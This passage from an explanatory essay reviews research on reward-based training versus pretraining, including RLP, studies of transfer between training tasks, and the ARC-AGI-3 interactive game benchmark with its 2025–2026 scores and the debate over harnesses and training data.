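| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 1% | 0% |
| Befunge: print two letters | 93% | 72–100% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0–2% |
| Befunge: factorials | 0% | 0% |

The Befunge printing results illustrate what pretraining on text makes possible. Several language models wrote working programs after being told the rules of a rare language and a goal in ordinary words. VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have no comparable ability. But the language models could hardly do anything more complicated in either language, even though the same tasks are easy for them in Python.

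Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' reasoning is tied to the forms in which they learned it. That is a reasonable interpretation of the failures, though the evidence for some is thin, as the Fibonacci test had only one problem. The results do not support leaving out pretraining, because the best model at Brainf\*\*k, o1, had both pretraining and extensive reward training, and no model trained on reward alone was tested. The six models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

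### Reward for predicting text

Han and colleagues propose using reward from the beginning of training. Two methods partly do this by rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text, so they don't need a program to check answers.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason before it predicts the next token, and give it an all-or-nothing reward for matching the text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) adds that their method uses a second model to leave out tokens that are easy to predict, and that its demonstrations started from a model already good at reasoning.

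Hatamizadeh and colleagues' own method, RLP, gives a graded reward. The model writes a thought $c$ and then predicts the next token $x$ of the text. The reward is the improvement over a prediction without the thought:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid \text{text so far},c)-\log \bar p(x\mid \text{text so far})$$

The baseline $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own weights. If this averaged model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, a thought that raises the probability to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.92, and one that lowers it to 0.1 gets −0.69. Training compares up to 16 thoughts at the same place in the text and makes the better ones more probable.

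Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared it with continued pretraining on the same text. They then gave every version the same further training on worked examples and checked answers. These are average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3% | 39.3% |
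| With continued pretraining | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| With RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP uses much more compute per token of text because the model has to write many thoughts. In a separate test with equal compute, the model with RLP scored 43.4% after 170 million tokens of text, and the one with ordinary pretraining scored 38.0% after 6 billion. This is good evidence that the method itself helps.

The gain on a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model was larger at first, from 42.8% to 61.3%. After the same further training, the model scored 65.3% without RLP and 68.1% with it. The advantage had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, so the model probably learns much of what it gained from RLP through ordinary training on worked examples and checked answers.

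RLP also outscored Reinforcement Pre-Training by 1.7 points when both used the same text and by 7.2 points when both used the same amount of compute. RLP's developers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. They also found that penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point lowered the average score from 42.2% to at most 41.4%. This agrees with Han and colleagues' criticism of such penalties, at least for a model that already writes sensible text.

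Both methods still depend on learning from people. Their reward depends on what a human author wrote next, and they start from models that have already learned a great deal from text. The Nemotron model had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens before RLP began. RLP would also be a poor way to train a network with random weights, because it trains the network to write thoughts that improve its predictions rather than directly training it to predict the text, and a random network's thoughts would contain nothing useful.

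### Language from random weights

Removing pretraining from a language model is much harder than removing human games from a Go program. Han and colleagues consider training from scratch on reward alone infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. A random five-token answer would be right about once in $10^{23}$ attempts with that vocabulary, compared with once in 100,000 with a vocabulary of ten tokens.

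Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games, and gradually increasing the vocabulary and difficulty. They expect the reasoning to be in the network's middle layers, which developers could then keep while retraining the input and output layers for ordinary language. They did not test this plan, and they leave open which tasks would work and how well the skill would transfer.

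Han and colleagues cite two encouraging results. Developers often pretrain models on computer code before ordinary text, which suggests that structured practice can transfer to language. And a transformer with random weights can learn modular arithmetic and match parentheses when training changes only its embeddings, the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back. Both results make transfer more plausible, but the first is little evidence that reward alone is enough, because models of code learn by predicting programs people wrote. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting experience during training is expensive, and that a narrow set of artificial tasks could limit a model just as human data might.

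Even an excellent reasoner trained this way would not know what people's words mean. A logic game can reward valid deduction, but it can't teach an agent that "elephant" refers to elephants, because that is a convention among English speakers. The agent would have to learn such conventions by reading, which is close to ordinary pretraining, or by talking to people and earning reward when they understood each other. Silver and colleagues' conjecture allows for both, but either way the agent's knowledge of what words mean would depend on what people already know.

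## Competence outside the trained tasks

A language model that learned most of its mathematics from text could still become more generally competent through reward, if practice on some tasks made it better at others. Controlled experiments on small models can show whether this happens, because researchers choose what the model practises. The strongest commercial models are much more capable, but outsiders who test them don't know what they trained on.

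### New rules and new cities

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written answers. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images, and two tasks whose rules they could change.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Both kinds of training started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of compute.

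| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. Training with reward on black suits raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning on black suits lowered it to 13.7%. Training with reward on routes in New York raised success in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning on those routes lowered it to 11.1%. The city figures match 3, 14 and 2 successes on 18 routes, so the test was probably small, but the gain from reward is too large to be luck.

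Reward training clearly transferred better than fine-tuning in this experiment, but its gains on the card game were modest, and the model still failed about 85% of the hands under the new rule. The fine-tuned model's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% also seems to have happened more because it kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for left and right than because it lost spatial skill.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) supports that interpretation. Lin fine-tuned models on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and varied the instructions during training. The models then handled unfamiliar instructions well. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also improved performance on harder versions, such as five-card hands or larger Sokoban boards. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reward training. The poor results of ordinary fine-tuning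 are therefore due as much to the examples as to the method.

Training with reward also worked only from a suitable starting model. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, every reward run on the card game failed, because the base model's responses were rambling and the checking program could not find an answer to reward. When they started from a model that had overfitted to the training rule, reward did not restore its performance on the new rule.

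The model could also revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Under the new card rule, reward training added 5.99 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, but 0.48 with one round and the same amount of computing, so much of what transferred may have been skill at using feedback.

### From mathematics to coding and conversation

Changing a rule in a card game leaves most of the task intact. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for broader transfer, across subjects. Among more than 20 public models, those trained with reinforcement learning carried their mathematical gains over to other subjects much better than those fine-tuned on solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and design.

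Huan and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, and another received rewards for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
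| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Recognising made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The coding result is the best evidence of transfer, since the model gained 10.9 points without training on any code. Planning improved far more, but fine-tuning improved it slightly more still. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, since the base model scored only 10.7%.

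Huan and colleagues sum up such results in a Transferability Index:

$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

An index above zero means that some improvement carried over. The size of the index is less informative, because a low starting score inflates the relative gain. The rise in planning from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as a gain of 511%. Without the planning test, the reward-trained model's index for other kinds of reasoning would fall from about 80 to about 15. A version fine-tuned on shorter solutions had an index of 741.5, mainly because it had gained little in mathematics.

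### Forgetting less

The largest differences between the two methods come from forgetting. On the instruction-following test, the reward-trained model scored 27.7 points higher than the fine-tuned one, but only 0.8 points higher than the base model. Fine-tuning had lowered the base model's score by 26.9 points, so almost all of the lead came from keeping an ability the model already had from pretraining.

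A likely reason is that reward training reinforces answers the model wrote itself, so the model can raise its score with fairly small changes. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce another model's text, including stylistic habits unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that the reward-trained model's next-token probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's than the fine-tuned model's did.

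Their measure of changes inside the network fits this explanation less well. On tests that need little reasoning, the internal shift was similar after reward training (36.9) and after fine-tuning on the longer solutions (38.2), but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1% respectively. How much a network changes therefore appears to be a poor predictor of how much it forgets.

Reducing forgetting matters for general competence because a model that learns mathematics but forgets how to hold a conversation has not become more general. But a model that never changed would also forget nothing, so low forgetting is not evidence of transfer. Showing transfer requires comparing the trained model with the starting model, and preferably also with a copy rewarded only for putting its answers in the right form. All the results on forgetting are compatible with the view that a model's breadth comes from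 pretraining, since they show that reward training preserves that breadth.

### Puzzles help mathematics more than mathematics helps puzzles

Some studies from 2026 report strong transfer, and others report almost none. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on constraint puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reward. Its pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 16% to 36%. The training after pretraining included no mathematics, so this is better evidence of transfer than earlier work that mixed puzzles with mathematics, but the 20-point gain reflects both the worked examples and the reward training.

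*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and tested them on ordinary problems after each stage of training. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 13% before training to 55% after fine-tuning and 65% after reward training. The paper attributes transfer to the reward stage, but 42 of the 52 points gained on this test came during fine-tuning.

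Transfer in the opposite direction seems much weaker. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested them on each. Models trained on logic reached about 97% accuracy on the logic test, while those trained on other subjects mostly levelled off near 30%. Models trained on puzzles reached about 30% on the puzzle test, and training on other subjects improved puzzle scores little or not at all.

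The paper's tentative explanation is that pretraining text contains few such problems. In the synthetic arithmetic experiments of Zhang and colleagues, reward likewise could not teach a model to reason in a setting that its pretraining had hardly covered. The explanation would also explain why puzzles can help with mathematics. Pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics, and careful work on puzzles may teach the model habits that help it use that material. If so, transfer between subjects depends on pretraining even when the reward comes from an unrelated task.

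*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives another reason to think that some mathematical gains don't require mathematical practice. It trained models on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model based on human preferences. The models improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models rewarded for correct mathematical answers. Rewarding correct answers produced only limited gains in writing and conversation, whatever the prompts. Larger gains required the preference-based reward, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended. These results are evidence against the idea that rewarding checkable answers will improve models at everything else, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

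Training on some tasks lowers performance on others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which mathematical training improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but lowered coding performance by 3.23%, the opposite of Huan and colleagues' result for coding. Training on all three gave the most even performance. In *Gym-V* (2026), a study of tasks with images, training on geometry transferred least of the six categories and lowered performance in some others. The study ranks categories by "transfer breadth", which adds up the gains and ignores the losses, so it overstates the benefit of training on any category that causes both.

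*Gym-V* also trained models on single games and tested them on others. Several kinds of training helped with FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, but most other gains were limited to the game the model had trained on. Training on FrozenLake lowered performance at 2048, a tile-merging game, by 2.7 points. The XLand agents, which trained on hundreds of thousands of games, transferred much better within their simulator, so variety probably matters more than game-playing itself.

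Developers can respond by choosing training tasks that also improve performance on other tasks. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that transfer varied sharply with the subject a model practised, and that the subject it was currently learning fastest was not necessarily the one that helped with others. Its method uses the direction of the weight changes to estimate whether practice on one subject will also improve the rest. The breadth of a model's competence therefore depends partly on the curriculum, as it did in XLand.

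### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

All these experiments test transfer to familiar kinds of questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that an AI system must learn to play without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games assume only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and other agents. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

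In ARC-AGI-3, the prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. A player has to try actions, work out their effects and guess the goal. The only clear sign of success is the end of a level. The designers aimed to keep the success rate of random play to at most one in 10,000 per level, except in some opening levels. The reward is therefore sparse, as in the maze, but here the player also has to work out what earns it.

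The paper describes goal-setting as drawing on the agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". A high score would not show that a system has such a drive, if "drive" means an intrinsic reward bonus. AdA experimented without one, and a language model may have learned to experiment from descriptions of people playing games.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes, relative to people who were new to the game. For a level that a person finishes in $h$ actions and the system in $a$, the score is

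$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last.

Suppose a system finishes the first three of these levels, matching the human figure on the first and taking twice as long on the next two. Its score for the game is

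$$\frac{1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times0.25}{15}=15\%.$$

Even at human speed, the system would score only 40%, because it did not finish the last two levels. A low score can therefore mean that a system was slow, got stuck early, or both.

### Small agents in the 2025 preview

A preview contest in the summer of 2025 used six games, three of them hidden from the entrants. Results from the hidden games appear in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which ranked entries by the number of levels they finished:

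| Entry | Method | Levels | Score for efficiency | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns during play | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Rules and a small network | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search through a graph of screens | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a custom notation | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |
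| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model | 5 | 4.37% | 7,226 |

The small agents finished far more levels than the language models, but only the winner also beat all the language models on efficiency. Fluxonian, one of the language-model entries, needed so few actions that its efficiency score was higher than that of Blind Squirrel, one of the small agents.

The winner, StochasticGoose, learned from changes to the screen instead of task reward. It trained its network to predict which actions would cause a change, then favoured those actions. In one public game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Like an intrinsic bonus, this signal doesn't depend on success, but it measures whether an action has an effect, not whether the effect is new. Every action provides a training example, whereas a finished level might come only after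 thousands of actions. The weakness is that a click that only switches something on and off looks as good as one that helps.

Blind Squirrel did use task success. Whenever its score improved, it worked backwards through the level to label each screen with its distance from the goal, then retrained a network to rank actions. Its lower result is weak evidence against learning from task reward, because the two agents also differed in most other ways.

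The contest rules favored this kind of search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a limit of up to 96,000 steps for each hidden game, and ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the games were too easy to solve by brute force. In notes to a podcast with the winning team, Tim Scarfe describes the team's method as brute force that collapsed once efficiency counted. The team won a prize in the 2026 contest with the successor to StochasticGoose, a pretrained Qwen model that writes code. According to ARC Prize, the team attributes its progress to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools made results worse.

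### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

Commercial models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation had compared each system with the second-best of ten human players. In April it switched to a more typical successful player, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then led with 0.50%. The next models scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

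Scores rose quickly in the summer. The figures below are for games that the foundation does not publish.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, as rescored | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | September | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's actions back and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

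With the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down rules and positions in its own compact notation and planned from them. ARC Prize found that once the best models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

Later models have reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table does not list the harness, but it gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so the later figures probably also come from runs with the developers' own context management. But one October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles without interaction.

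The results are strong evidence that one trained system can explore unfamiliar games and find their goals. They made the paper's March judgement that reasoning models had limited ability to handle new domains outdated. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Why the scores don't separate reward from pretraining

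Part of Astra's result comes from the harness rather than training. Changing the harness raised its best score by 37 points with the same weights. With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", while on the standard harness it reached only 62.7% at the maximum setting.

The same issue had come up in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% officially but 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, after OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. These scores differ fivefold, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to a threefold gain, so they may cover different games. OpenAI also describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six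 levels with the two settings enabled.

Chollet accepts general settings of this kind, as long as the developer didn't build them for the benchmark, but he doesn't accept custom strategies. In the foundation's tests, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

Training data is harder for outsiders to examine. A developer could have rewarded its model for winning thousands of generated puzzle games, fine-tuned it on recordings of people solving such games, improved its pretraining, or trained it on computer tasks whose benefits carried over. Any of these could lead to the same score, and the developers of the leading models have not disclosed their full training mix. Some developers have published the exact share of computing they used for training with reward, but that figure would not distinguish these cases.

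Some evidence suggests that models have been prepared for this kind of test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on its older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had not supplied the colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as strong evidence that the training data included those puzzles. It also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, so copying an answer is difficult, but practice with the general format could still help.

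Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and has not explained the gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, while ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Both may be right, because results on Witness can't show what Anthropic used in training.

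Even if a company trained its model on puzzle games, the result could still support a limited version of "reward is enough", since the XLand agents also learned to play new games by practicing on others. But we can't tell from a final score whether the company rewarded only winning. It might also have rewarded useful experiments and corrected mistakes, which would be shaped reward, and it might have added a novelty bonus.

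According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the base models available in March 2026 still did poorly on the foundation's oldest puzzles unless they could reason at length before answering. This suggests that pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the recent scores. Reward alone is just as unlikely to explain them, because every system near the top of the table began with pretraining.

### What a developer could publish

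A developer could settle much of this by releasing scores for the same model before, during and after reward training, using the same harness and number of attempts each time. The base model might need a few examples to produce legal moves at all. Its results over thousands of attempts would show how much of the ability it already had before reward training.

The developer would also have to disclose which tasks it used for reward, how closely any of them resembled ARC-AGI-3, and whether the reward included a bonus or credit for intermediate steps. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether success after reward training reflected broad transfer or practice on near-copies of the test.

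The most informative experiment would vary pretraining and reward training separately. These scores are invented:

| | Reward training without games | Reward training with games |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without material about games | 1% | 10% |
| Pretraining with material about games | 5% | 60% |

In this example, practising games adds 9 points after one kind of pretraining and 55 after the other. Most of the gain requires both the second kind of pretraining and the practice, so no separate share of the 60% can be credited to reward. The left-hand column would show how well training with reward on other work, such as mathematics or code, transfers to games. A further run that taught the same games by imitation would show whether the benefit came from reward or just from seeing games.

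Training four versions of a flagship model would be extremely expensive. A developer could run the comparison on small models instead, but they may score close to zero in every condition, as the leading models did in March. Independent researchers could contribute more cheaply by writing new games after a model's training has finished and keeping the games private until they have tested the model.
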